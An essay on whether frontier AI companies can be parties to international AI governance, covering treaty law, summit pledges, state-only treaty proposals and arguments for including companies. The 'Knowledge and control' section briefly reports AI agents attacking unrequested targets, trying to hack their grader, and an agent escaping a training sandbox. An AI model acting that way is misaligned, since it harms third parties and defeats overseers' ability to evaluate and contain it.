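# Frontier AI companies as direct parties to international AI governance arrangements

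## What it means for a company to be a party

International AI governance is the body of agreements, standards and shared institutions through which governments try to manage the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence across borders. Until 2023, nearly every proposal for it assumed that states would make the agreements and then regulate their own companies. Companies that build AI have since appeared alongside governments at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in November 2026, and in Seoul and Paris they made promises of their own. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as signatories together with France and Japan.

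Under treaty law, frontier AI companies cannot be parties, because only states and some organisations that states create can be parties to a treaty. But most AI governance arrangements are not treaties, so AI policy needs a broader definition. In this broader sense, a party is an actor that itself makes a commitment in an arrangement, rather than one that only attends, gives advice or follows rules made by its own state. A company can be a party in this sense without owing anyone a legal duty.

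### The companies and what they control

A frontier AI company develops general-purpose AI models at or near the most advanced current level. The term follows the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Which companies qualify therefore changes as the technology does. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but these are some months behind the best closed models. Summit signatory lists are a poor guide to which companies are at the frontier. The Paris signatories include Synthesia, which makes AI video, and Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models, but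 not Google.

These companies interest diplomats because they control four things that governments mostly do not.

Frontier AI companies control their most capable models and the computing used to train them. A model's weights are a large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it or strip out its safeguards. Developers keep the weights of their most capable models to themselves. They also own or rent the data centres where they train models, so they can halt a training run. The Paris text has developers promise a means of shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use, when outsiders may not know that the models exist.

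The third is test results. The developer usually tests a new model before anyone else can, and it chooses which results to share. The Seoul text says companies should share more sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments (those of the countries where they are headquartered), but only "as appropriate". The last is the decision to release. The UK and Republic of Korea governments obtained a promise from companies to set thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to build or deploy a model that crossed them. Home governments may give input on the thresholds, but the company sets them, judges whether a model has reached them and acts on that judgment.

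A legislature can pass laws about all four, so control over them is more practical than legal. But a government that wants to enforce such laws has to understand what it is regulating, and in 2023 few did. The main response has been to set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, where possible before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement at Bletchley Park, announced the launch of a British institute, whose first milestone was to build an evaluation process in time for the next generation of models. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

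### Why a company cannot ordinarily join a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". This excludes oral agreements, as well as contracts between two states under the ordinary national law of one of them. A document's title does not affect whether it is a treaty. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that prepared the text, noted in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that an "agreed minute" or a memorandum of understanding can be one. The Commission considered adding an intention to create obligations under international law to the definition, but decided that the words "governed by international law" already covered intention, so far as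 it was relevant.

The Convention defines a "party" just as narrowly, as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Article 6 recognises every state's capacity to conclude treaties and mentions no other entity. Article 7 covers the people who act for states. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can do so by virtue of their office, while most others need a document known as full powers. A company's chief executive has no such office and no state to act for. A signature without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The Commission recalled a 1951 convention on the naming of cheeses, which one delegate signed for both Norway and Sweden although he apparently had authority only from Norway.

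Under Article 3, agreements between states and "other subjects of international law" fall outside the Convention but keep whatever legal force they otherwise have. The Commission's examples of such subjects were international organisations and insurgent communities. International organisations later received their own rules in a second Vienna Convention, the *VCLTIO* (1986), but companies never did. Melissa Durkee, a law professor who studied the role of business in treaty-making, describes the result in *The Business of Treaties* (2016) as a legal void. On her account, orthodox doctrine has treated states as the only lawmakers since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, so international law reaches companies by requiring states to regulate them. She allows for a few narrow exceptions.

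Companies cannot ordinarily be parties to treaties, but states could in principle agree to change this, as they did for international organisations. Durkee sketches two ways the law might respond to business. In what she calls an administrative model, public officials still make the decisions, and the law disciplines the private input they receive. In a market model, the division between public and private disappears, and everyone with a stake bargains as an equal under something like a contract. Only the market model would make companies parties in a full sense. General treaty law has adopted neither model, and whether it should is still debated. Alsudais (2026), in *Beyond the State-Centric Binary*, calls the state-centric framework increasingly inadequate for multinational companies whose economic and regulatory power rivals that of states.

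### The Anglo-Iranian Oil case

The best-known test of whether a company's agreement with a state can count as a treaty came from the oil industry. In November 1932 the Iranian government decided to cancel the concession under which a British company, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, extracted Iran's oil. Britain took the matter to the Council of the League of Nations. With the Council's mediation, Iran and the company negotiated a new concession, which they signed in Tehran on 29 April 1933. Iran's parliament ratified it, the text went into the Council's records, and both governments expressed satisfaction.

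In 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry, and Britain sued on behalf of the company, by then called Anglo-Iranian, at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. Iran had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties or conventions that it had accepted after ratifying its declaration in 1932. Britain therefore needed a later treaty, and it argued, among other things, that the 1933 concession was both a contract between Iran and the company and a treaty between Iran and Britain.

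The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), calling the document "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to it, so neither government could hold the other to the contract's obligations. The League's mediation did not change this, because Britain had only been exercising its right to protect one of its nationals. The Court also rejected Britain's other arguments for jurisdiction. It found by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction, and it never ruled on whether the nationalisation was lawful.

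The Court held that a company's agreement with one government does not become an agreement between governments merely because the company's home state helped to bring it about. It did not find that the contract was worthless, or that a company could never hold rights under international law. By the same reasoning, a government that hosts an AI summit and announces what its companies have promised does not become bound by those promises by doing so. If a company breaks its promise, other states have no treaty claim against its home government on that ground alone.

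### Six forms of involvement

A company can be involved in many ways that fall between having no role and sitting as an equal with states. Six forms of involvement recur, ranging roughly from weak to strong.

1. The home state regulates the company. States make the agreement and each turns it into national law. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, for example, governments undertake to make bribery of foreign officials a crime, and a company that pays a bribe answers to a national prosecutor.

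2. States consult the company or let it observe. A business working group campaigned for the Cape Town Convention of 2001, which deals with the financing of aircraft and other mobile equipment, and one legal scholar whom Durkee cites judged its work indispensable. It was not a party to the result.

3. A non-binding statement names the company. At Bletchley Park the UK government listed ten companies alongside ten countries and the European Union as having "recognised" the importance of working together on testing.

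4. The company makes a voluntary commitment, a public promise that creates no legal duty by itself. Sixteen companies did this in Seoul when they undertook to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will assess and limit severe risks.

5. A contract binds the company to a government or an international body. The Iranian concession of 1933 is an example. It was no treaty, but it had an arbitration clause, which a summit pledge does not.

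6. The company has a vote. Votes for business are rare in bodies that states have set up. The nearest familiar case is the International Labour Organization, where each country's delegation to the annual conference includes an employers' delegate who votes independently of the government. That delegate speaks for employers in general. Individual companies do vote in the association that oversees private security firms.

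The order is rough because it combines how far an arrangement binds a company with how much say the company has in it. Regulation through the home state ranks lowest as a form of participation, but it is the most likely to lead to a fine. Consultation can give companies more influence than its modest formal status suggests. Durkee found that in some treaties business takes part at every stage, from design and drafting to ratification and implementation, and that no international law regulates this. American law, by contrast, requires lobbyists to disclose what they do. More than 4,000 non-governmental organisations have used a formal United Nations procedure to become accredited consultants, but ordinary businesses have no equivalent.

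When a company's say grows faster than its duties, people start to worry about regulatory capture, the steering of rules or regulators towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, because officials who depend on an industry for information and expertise can come to share its view of the problem.

### What "signed" means

Newspapers and governments report that companies have "signed" AI agreements. In treaty law, a signature either fixes the text as final or expresses a state's consent to be bound, depending on what the negotiating states have agreed. If they have agreed on ratification, the International Law Commission's articles require it before the treaty binds. A company's signature on a summit text has neither effect. Some of these texts may not have been signed in the usual sense. The Bletchley testing document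 is a statement by the chair. In the Seoul text, the two host governments announce that companies "have agreed to" the commitments, and the phrase "undersigned organisations" appears only later.

The Paris text is the closest to a joint signing, but its published versions differ in both signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and notes that the statement "remains open to new endorsements". The list on Government.nl, published a day later, has nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI and all the civil society organisations. Both lists give the date of signature as Monday 9 November. The Canadian version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management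 as the matters that need urgent results, while the Dutch version and the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) from the Élysée, the French president's office, add verification. Treaty negotiators fix a final text before anyone consents to it, so that it is clear which version each signatory accepted.

The Paris text does not appear to be a treaty, even among the governments. It has no clause on entry into force, ratification or withdrawal, and it reads as a plan for cooperation, so it is hard to see an intention to create obligations under international law. The governments' leaders had the authority to make a treaty, and the presence of companies would not necessarily have prevented one. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth.

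The companies' role is clearer from the verbs in the text than from the list of names. Developers "commit" to disclose what their models can do and to build shutdown mechanisms. They "acknowledge" the danger that people will remove a model's safeguards, and they "recognize" the importance of continuous internal risk management. Only "commit" makes a company a party to anything, and only in the wider, non-legal sense.

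## The case for agreements among states alone

Proposals for an AI treaty predate some of the companies that signed in Paris. Grant Wilson, a lawyer who worked on catastrophic risk, published *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded. Nobody could have drawn up a useful list of frontier AI companies to invite then, which helps explain why early writers treated states as the natural parties. They often did so without arguing the point at length, so their reasoning has to be inferred partly from the institutions they designed.

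### Treaty proposals from 2013 to 2020

Wilson grouped AI with bioengineering and nanotechnology as technologies whose misuse or failure could cause global harm. He argued that no existing treaty dealt adequately with such risks and that states should conclude one. It would include the precautionary principle (that a lack of full scientific proof is no reason to delay protective measures), a body of experts, laboratory safeguards and some oversight of scientific publication. States would join the treaty, take on its duties and enforce them at home. National rules would apply to a company's laboratory in the same way as to a university's.

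*The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2016), by J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel, takes the same approach. It argues that international law should address machines far more intelligent than people before anyone builds one. Governments would make the rules and apply them to researchers and firms on their own territory.

In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) were concerned with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people at most intellectual tasks. To end the race, they proposed a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" that the United Nations would sponsor and its member states would ratify. A UN agency would oversee AGI development for humanitarian ends. In their analysis, companies can compete in the race, but only states would be parties to the treaty.

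*The United Nation's Capability to Manage Existential Risks with a Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (Nindler, 2019) examines existing institutions. Working through the United Nations settles membership, since only states can join. It also largely settles enforcement, because the Security Council is the only United Nations body that can impose binding measures on every member to protect international peace. Even the Council usually acts on private actors through governments. Its Resolution 1540 of 2004, for example, requires all states to pass laws that stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

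Erdélyi and Goldsmith's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposes a looser arrangement, an international AI organisation that would act as a forum and set standards. Governments would be its members. It would begin informally and rely on soft law, meaning standards and recommendations that create no legal duty, and national regulators would decide whether to turn its standards into law. Industry and academic specialists would contribute expertise. Among the treaty-minded proposals of the period, this one comes closest to giving companies a recognised role, though as advisers.

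By 2020 there were enough such ideas for Cihon, Maas and Kemp to ask, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, whether a single global body was desirable at all. Comparing AI with older fields of international cooperation, they found that a central body could save effort and carry more political weight, but could also be slow, and hard to repair if badly designed. Strict rules would keep some states out, while rules mild enough to attract every state might achieve little. The paper does not propose a particular treaty, so it does not specify parties or enforcement powers. But the central institution it considers is of the familiar intergovernmental kind, and private initiatives belong mainly to the fragmented landscape that such an institution would replace or coordinate.

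### What only states can do

The simplest argument for agreements among states alone is that an agreement needs someone who can enforce it. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five international security arrangements as possible models for AI. These cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and exports of arms and sensitive technology. All five are arrangements among states, even where private industry makes or handles what they control.

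The International Atomic Energy Agency shows how enforcement works. Its inspectors check whether a state is secretly building nuclear facilities and report to a board of 35 governments. If the board finds a breach, it can refer the matter to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions that every member state must carry out through its own law. A company could supply inspectors with information, and might do so better than a government, but it could not freeze a bank account, close a port or send anyone to prison.

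The Chemical Weapons Convention binds companies through their governments. Each of its 193 member states must prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing what the treaty prohibits the state from doing, and must back the ban with criminal penalties. International inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants. The companies that own these plants never signed the convention, but it applies to them whether or not they consent. This is an advantage over a pledge, which covers only the companies willing to make it.

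States also last longer than companies, or at least their treaty obligations are more likely to survive them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty to reduce their nuclear weapons, in 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up later that year. The treaty took effect in 1994 with Russia and three other successor states in the Soviet Union's place. An AI company's owners can sell it, dissolve it or move it to another country, and its staff can leave. Inflection AI was on the participant list for the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its employees. Inflection still signed the Seoul commitments two months later, but it had lost much of what had made it worth inviting. A company that takes over another normally takes over its contracts too, but a voluntary commitment creates no legal obligation to pass on to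 the new owner.

Supporters of state-only agreements can also argue that governments answer to a public, while directors answer mainly to a company's owners. This argument is good for elected governments but much weaker for governments that no election can remove. It still has some force because people in a country with no frontier AI company have no vote in OpenAI or Google, while a treaty open to all states gives their government at least one voice.

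Equal standing would also let companies help write the rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, makes decisions by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that critics accuse Russia of using this rule to block updates to the control lists alone. If companies voted in an AI body that required consensus, any one of them could veto a limit on its own products. Majority voting would remove the veto, but the companies would still be a bloc with a shared commercial interest. An international body can instead recognise technical capability by giving seats to states. On the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, 13 of the 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. An AI agency could likewise reserve seats for the countries where frontier AI companies are based, without giving the companies a vote.

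None of this guarantees that states will comply. Wasil and colleagues describe a breach or suspected breach in all five of their cases. Iran hid nuclear work until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, the successor to START I, and then suspended its participation. Syria used chemical weapons. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and defectors revealed it. States have the power to enforce an agreement but may still choose not to comply with it. The more important difference among the five cases seems to be whether anyone has the right to inspect.

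The biological weapons case also shows that companies' interests can influence negotiations in which companies have no vote. The United States rejected a proposed way to verify compliance with the convention, partly to protect companies' proprietary information, and that concern helped to defeat the proposal. Defenders of state-only agreements can fairly reply that a government at least had to take responsibility for the decision, but they would still be conceding that formal membership is only part of the problem.

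### Exceptions in the earlier literature

Some writers before 2023 did give companies a role, mostly outside treaties. In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015), Gary Marchant, a law professor, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, proposed "governance coordinating committees" in response to what lawyers call the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than legislatures can respond. A committee would bring together the agencies, companies, campaign groups and researchers already concerned with a technology. It would track what each was doing, look for gaps and overlaps, and try to get the right people to deal with them. Marchant and Wallach later applied the idea to the international governance of AI and robotics.

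Companies would be full participants in such a committee, but it could not legislate or punish, so taking part would commit them to little. Marchant and Wallach proposed it as a way to make progress while formal law caught up, and it could operate alongside a treaty among states.

Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) gives companies more influence. Cihon looked at bodies that set technical standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization, where countries vote through national standards bodies but experts who work for companies do much of the drafting. The standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules give them weight, because a government that writes a technical regulation must generally base it on the relevant international standard where one exists. A text that company engineers helped to draft can therefore shape the law in countries whose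 officials had little part in writing it. Cihon encouraged AI developers to take part in this work and to bring their own safety practices to it, but he did not suggest that they should join treaties.

Of these papers, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, focuses most on companies. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time. All three were concerned that competing developers might each spend less on safety than they would like, for fear of falling behind. They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely and used a simple model to show how these fit together.

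Suppose that a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*. Let *a* be what the developer gains if both are careful, *b* what it gains if it alone is careful, *c* what it gains if it alone cuts corners, and *d* what it gains if both cut corners. Being careful is the better choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each condition in the paper changes one term. Trust between developers raises *p*, a larger shared benefit from cooperation raises *a*, and less exposure to a rival's bad faith raises *b*. The term *c* is low if cheating brings only a small advantage, and *d* is low if a careless race would hurt everyone. Developers can affect several of these terms without any government, for example by working together on safety research or letting outsiders check what they do.

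The model also shows that such cooperation fails when *c* is greater than *a* and *d* is greater than *b*. Cutting corners is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so trust cannot help. A fine for cutting corners lowers both *c* and *d*. If the fine is larger than both *c* − *a* and *d* − *b*, and the company expects to pay it, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Only a state can impose that kind of fine. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield discussed regulation and liability law as sources of incentives alongside cooperation between developers. Their paper is an exception to the focus on states, but not an argument that companies could do without them.

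The treaties that scholars proposed before 2023 can fairly be called state-centric, because states would join and enforce them. The wider literature on AI governance gave companies a larger role, in which they drafted standards, sat on committees and cooperated with each other. Writers on treaties and writers on companies had little need to engage with each other's work, since the former tended to assume that governments could control their companies and the latter that treaties were far off. Before 2023, few proposals put company and government commitments in the same international arrangement.

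### Certifying countries instead of companies

The state-only approach continued after companies began to appear at summits. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, is one of its most developed versions. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than firms or individual AI projects.

States would first agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI. Each would write these into law and set up a regulator to license and supervise developers. An international organisation would then examine each country's system and certify those that met the standards. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. Both restrictions could be conditions of certification, so that a country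 could not keep its certificate while trading freely with uncertified ones.

The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' oversight of aviation safety, and those governments regulate the airlines. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries more warily. In each case a company suffers commercially if its government fails to regulate properly. An AI developer in an uncertified country would have the same reason to want better regulation, though it might only want its country to be certified.

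Certifying countries also reduces the access that an international body needs. Foreign inspectors would have to examine a developer's models and perhaps its trade secrets to certify it directly, but they could concentrate on the regulator's powers, staff and record when certifying a jurisdiction. That should make the arrangement easier for governments to accept. But the international body would then depend on national regulators to find out what happens inside companies.

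*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a similar system built around computing power. Governments would first require companies to report very large training runs, protect their models from theft, declare large data centres and share safety test results. These requirements could later grow into inspections and official approval before training or release. An international agency would monitor and certify these national regimes. A further agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar states without a certified regime from importing advanced AI chips. Within each country, the government could likewise stop a company that refused oversight from accumulating the chips it needed.

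Belfield thinks this is practical because so few companies are involved. He estimates that governance of frontier AI can concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Many steps in the production of AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while the items overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that controls nuclear exports, each have between 6 and 59. He says the plan depends on computing power remaining the main driver of progress. If better algorithms allowed developers to train dangerous models on modest hardware, or to spread training across many small sites, controlling chips would achieve much less.

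Even Belfield's framework, which treats companies as objects of regulation in its first three proposals, makes them partners in the fourth. Under that proposal, the United States, its allies and private developers would carry out the largest training runs together at highly secure facilities, with governments in the lead. Belfield argues that this partnership could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or by single countries.

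Powerful states that do not want to regulate are a harder problem for certification. Belfield listed the 2023 US executive order on AI among the foundations of the emerging system, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Threatening to withhold chips would put little pressure on the United States, because its companies design most of the advanced ones. Banning imports that involve American AI would also hurt the countries imposing the ban. The system gives small and medium-sized countries a strong reason to regulate, but the countries with the most capable developers are the hardest to pressure.

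### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has produced a binding AI treaty on the traditional model. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. Council of Europe members, non-European states and the European Union can join it, but private companies cannot. Company representatives took part in the negotiations as observers, alongside civil society groups and academics.

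Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. A company that runs a benefits system for a ministry is therefore covered by all the convention's principles and obligations. For all other private activity, the party must "address" risks and impacts in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the same obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and it can change its declaration later.

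This clause was a compromise. During the negotiations, the United States had pressed for a treaty that would cover public bodies and leave each country to decide whether to include the private sector. The final text requires governments to address private companies in some way, but gives them a great deal of freedom over how. One country could comply by passing detailed legislation and another by relying largely on guidance.

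Other exclusions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier AI company's most capable model may spend months at that stage, so the binding convention does not apply during much of the period that the Paris declaration covers.

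The convention relies on its parties for enforcement. Each must provide remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate and set up independent oversight at home. Governments report on what they have done to a conference of the parties, which meets to discuss how the convention is working. The convention provides for no international court to hear complaints and no international fines. A company that breaks the rules answers to a national authority under whatever law that country has adopted.

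The convention has also been slow to gather ratifications, which a political declaration does not need. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, dates the European Union's ratification to 15 May 2026, about twenty months after the Union signed. The entry lists no date of entry into force for the Union. Canada and Japan both signed in February 2025, and the entry lists no ratification by either. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The European Union's ratification counts only towards the total of five.

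### The World AI Cooperation Organization

A much newer treaty follows the same membership rule. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign an agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), the agreement establishes "an independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai. China's foreign minister signed for China, and ministers or senior officials signed for Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, also named Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders.

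The organisation has grown since then. On 9 November, the day of the Paris signing, Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported that it had 38 founding member states and that China had become the first to ratify the agreement. Russia's government accepted the agreement nine days later. Kazakov (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, noted that the Russian foreign ministry must now formally notify China.

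The official accounts of the Shanghai agreement give companies no membership, vote or reserved seat. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership as subjects of the agreement, and describes the members as countries that will work together on the basis of sovereign equality. Companies could still be involved in the organisation's work. Its plans include matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, promoting cooperation between industries and encouraging shared open-source projects. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body for communications cooperation among post-Soviet states, adds the harmonisation of technical standards. Companies will supply much of the technology and probably many of the engineers for this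 work, which would give them the kind of practical influence that Cihon described in standards bodies without making them parties.

At the conference that followed the signing, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The remark supports public authority over private power, but it is also a criticism of agreements among a few rich states. The 29 founders avoid that criticism better than most AI summits do, since many are developing countries. They do less well at covering the companies that matter most. The founders came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so they did not include the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

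The agreement also appears to require little of the states that have joined. CCTV News presents the organisation as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says that membership will not place unnecessary limits on a country's AI development. The official accounts mention no inspections, licensing or duty to regulate frontier AI companies. Governments have used the strongest legal form available to them but, as far as the published descriptions show, have included very few obligations for developers. The promises made in Paris were specific but had a much weaker legal form.

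## The case for including companies

Governments have powers no company has, but they may struggle to use them on a technology they neither build nor fully understand. Writers who want companies included in international AI agreements usually start from that worry. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) is the best-known version of their argument. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who founded a political risk consultancy. Mustafa Suleyman was running Inflection AI at the time, so his own company could have gained a place under the proposal.

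The case for including companies has four premises. Companies have the knowledge about advanced AI and control over it. They operate across borders, while most laws apply only within one country. Treaties take years, which is too slow for models that change within months. Only a few companies work at the frontier, so commitments from them would cover most frontier work. Bremmer and Suleyman concluded that any arrangement without "the real agents of AI power" would fail.

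### What the 2023 proposals offered companies

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted companies to take part in summits and to be "signatories to any agreements on AI", but without the rights of states. Governments would decide some matters alone and keep a final veto over policy, and they would have to guard against regulatory capture. Bremmer and Suleyman did not consider voluntary pledges, including one that Inflection had made that July, a substitute for binding law.

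The institutions in the essay give companies a smaller role than this principle suggests. A scientific panel would advise governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The United States and China would try to prevent an AI arms race, perhaps with a third party monitoring chips and data centres. A "Geotechnology Stability Board" would respond to AI crises and could have dangerous open-source models taken offline. It is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators. Bremmer and Suleyman say their board would deal directly with large technology companies, but they do not give those companies seats, so a company's position would be close to that of a big bank that talks constantly to its regulators.

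In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the leading developers would have to coordinate as they approached superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Governments could set up a joint project for existing developers to join, or developers could make an agreement, backed by a new international organisation, to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year. The organisation would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above a threshold of capability or computing power. Companies would begin by voluntarily doing what the organisation might later require, and countries would then make those requirements law.

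Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist, had proposed something looser in *The Economist* that April. They called for a neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI, with guidance and support from governments, large technology companies, non-profit groups and academics. They argued that no solution would succeed unless both governments and companies supported it. Their article did not specify who would vote or sign. Reuel also co-wrote the 2023 proposal to certify jurisdictions rather than companies, so she evidently saw the two approaches as compatible.

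*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of international AI governance among four possible bodies. Staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write the paper. The Commission on Frontier AI would be an intergovernmental body that seeks scientific consensus. The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and might monitor compliance, possibly with industry groups. Its members could be governments alone or include others. The AI Safety Project would bring together researchers, who would need companies to give them access to the companies' models.

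Companies would have their clearest formal role in the fourth body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, an international public-private partnership. States and development programmes would pool money, which the Collaborative would use to buy access to advanced models or to pay developers for technology suited to people the market serves badly. Local businesses and governments would help put the technology to use. One precedent is Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts with pharmaceutical companies for vaccines in low-income countries and has vaccine manufacturers on its board. In a more ambitious version of the Collaborative, countries would get access only if they joined an agreement on AI safety.

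A developer in the Collaborative would be a supplier under contract, which would give the other party more than a summit pledge does. But the contract would cover what the company supplied and might not limit what it built for itself. Ho and colleagues also warn that distributing general-purpose models widely could spread dangerous capabilities, and that countries without the necessary infrastructure and training might benefit little. Of these four proposals, only Bremmer and Suleyman's would have companies sign international AI agreements as a general rule.

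### Knowledge and control

Spending figures support the premise about knowledge. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts the US government's spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers investment of all kinds, but the gap is large enough to explain why officials need to ask companies how their models work.

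However, companies' own knowledge is limited. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and events in 2026 support this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. An outside body can learn a good deal about a company's models if it has access to them.

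Amodei proposes to make outside evaluators' access to frontier companies permanent. The evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of an employee, checking safety practices and reporting incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Regulators can do this without the bank signing an international agreement. Companies' knowledge is therefore a reason to consult them and give outsiders access to them, but it does little to show that they should be parties to international agreements.

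Companies' control over their own systems is a better argument for making them parties, because they can act before any law exists. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. A promise from a company that can stop a training run is useful while governments are still drafting a law. But control is also the usual reason for regulating a company, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that regulation doesn't require the company's signature, so control justifies making companies parties mainly where the law is missing or late.

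### Operating across borders

Bremmer and Suleyman argue that regulating AI in some countries is of little use if it remains unregulated in others, because a released model can spread everywhere. Ho and colleagues similarly argue that a country's rules may fail even on its own territory, because people can use AI products from abroad and the effects of accidents and misuse can cross borders. A company, however, can adopt one policy for all its offices and data centres without waiting for each host country to legislate.

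This advantage is real but easy to exaggerate. A model may cross a border in seconds, but its developer still has a headquarters, staff and data centres that some government can reach. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves made an exception for China, which they said had integrated its technology companies into the state. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) describes states elsewhere trying to assert their own control in response to the power of technology companies. In 2025 Bremmer revisited his predictions in an essay whose subtitle, as GZERO Media reported, refers to a "frightening fusion" of technological and state power. If the two are merging, an American company that signs an agreement is less independent of Washington than the original argument implied.

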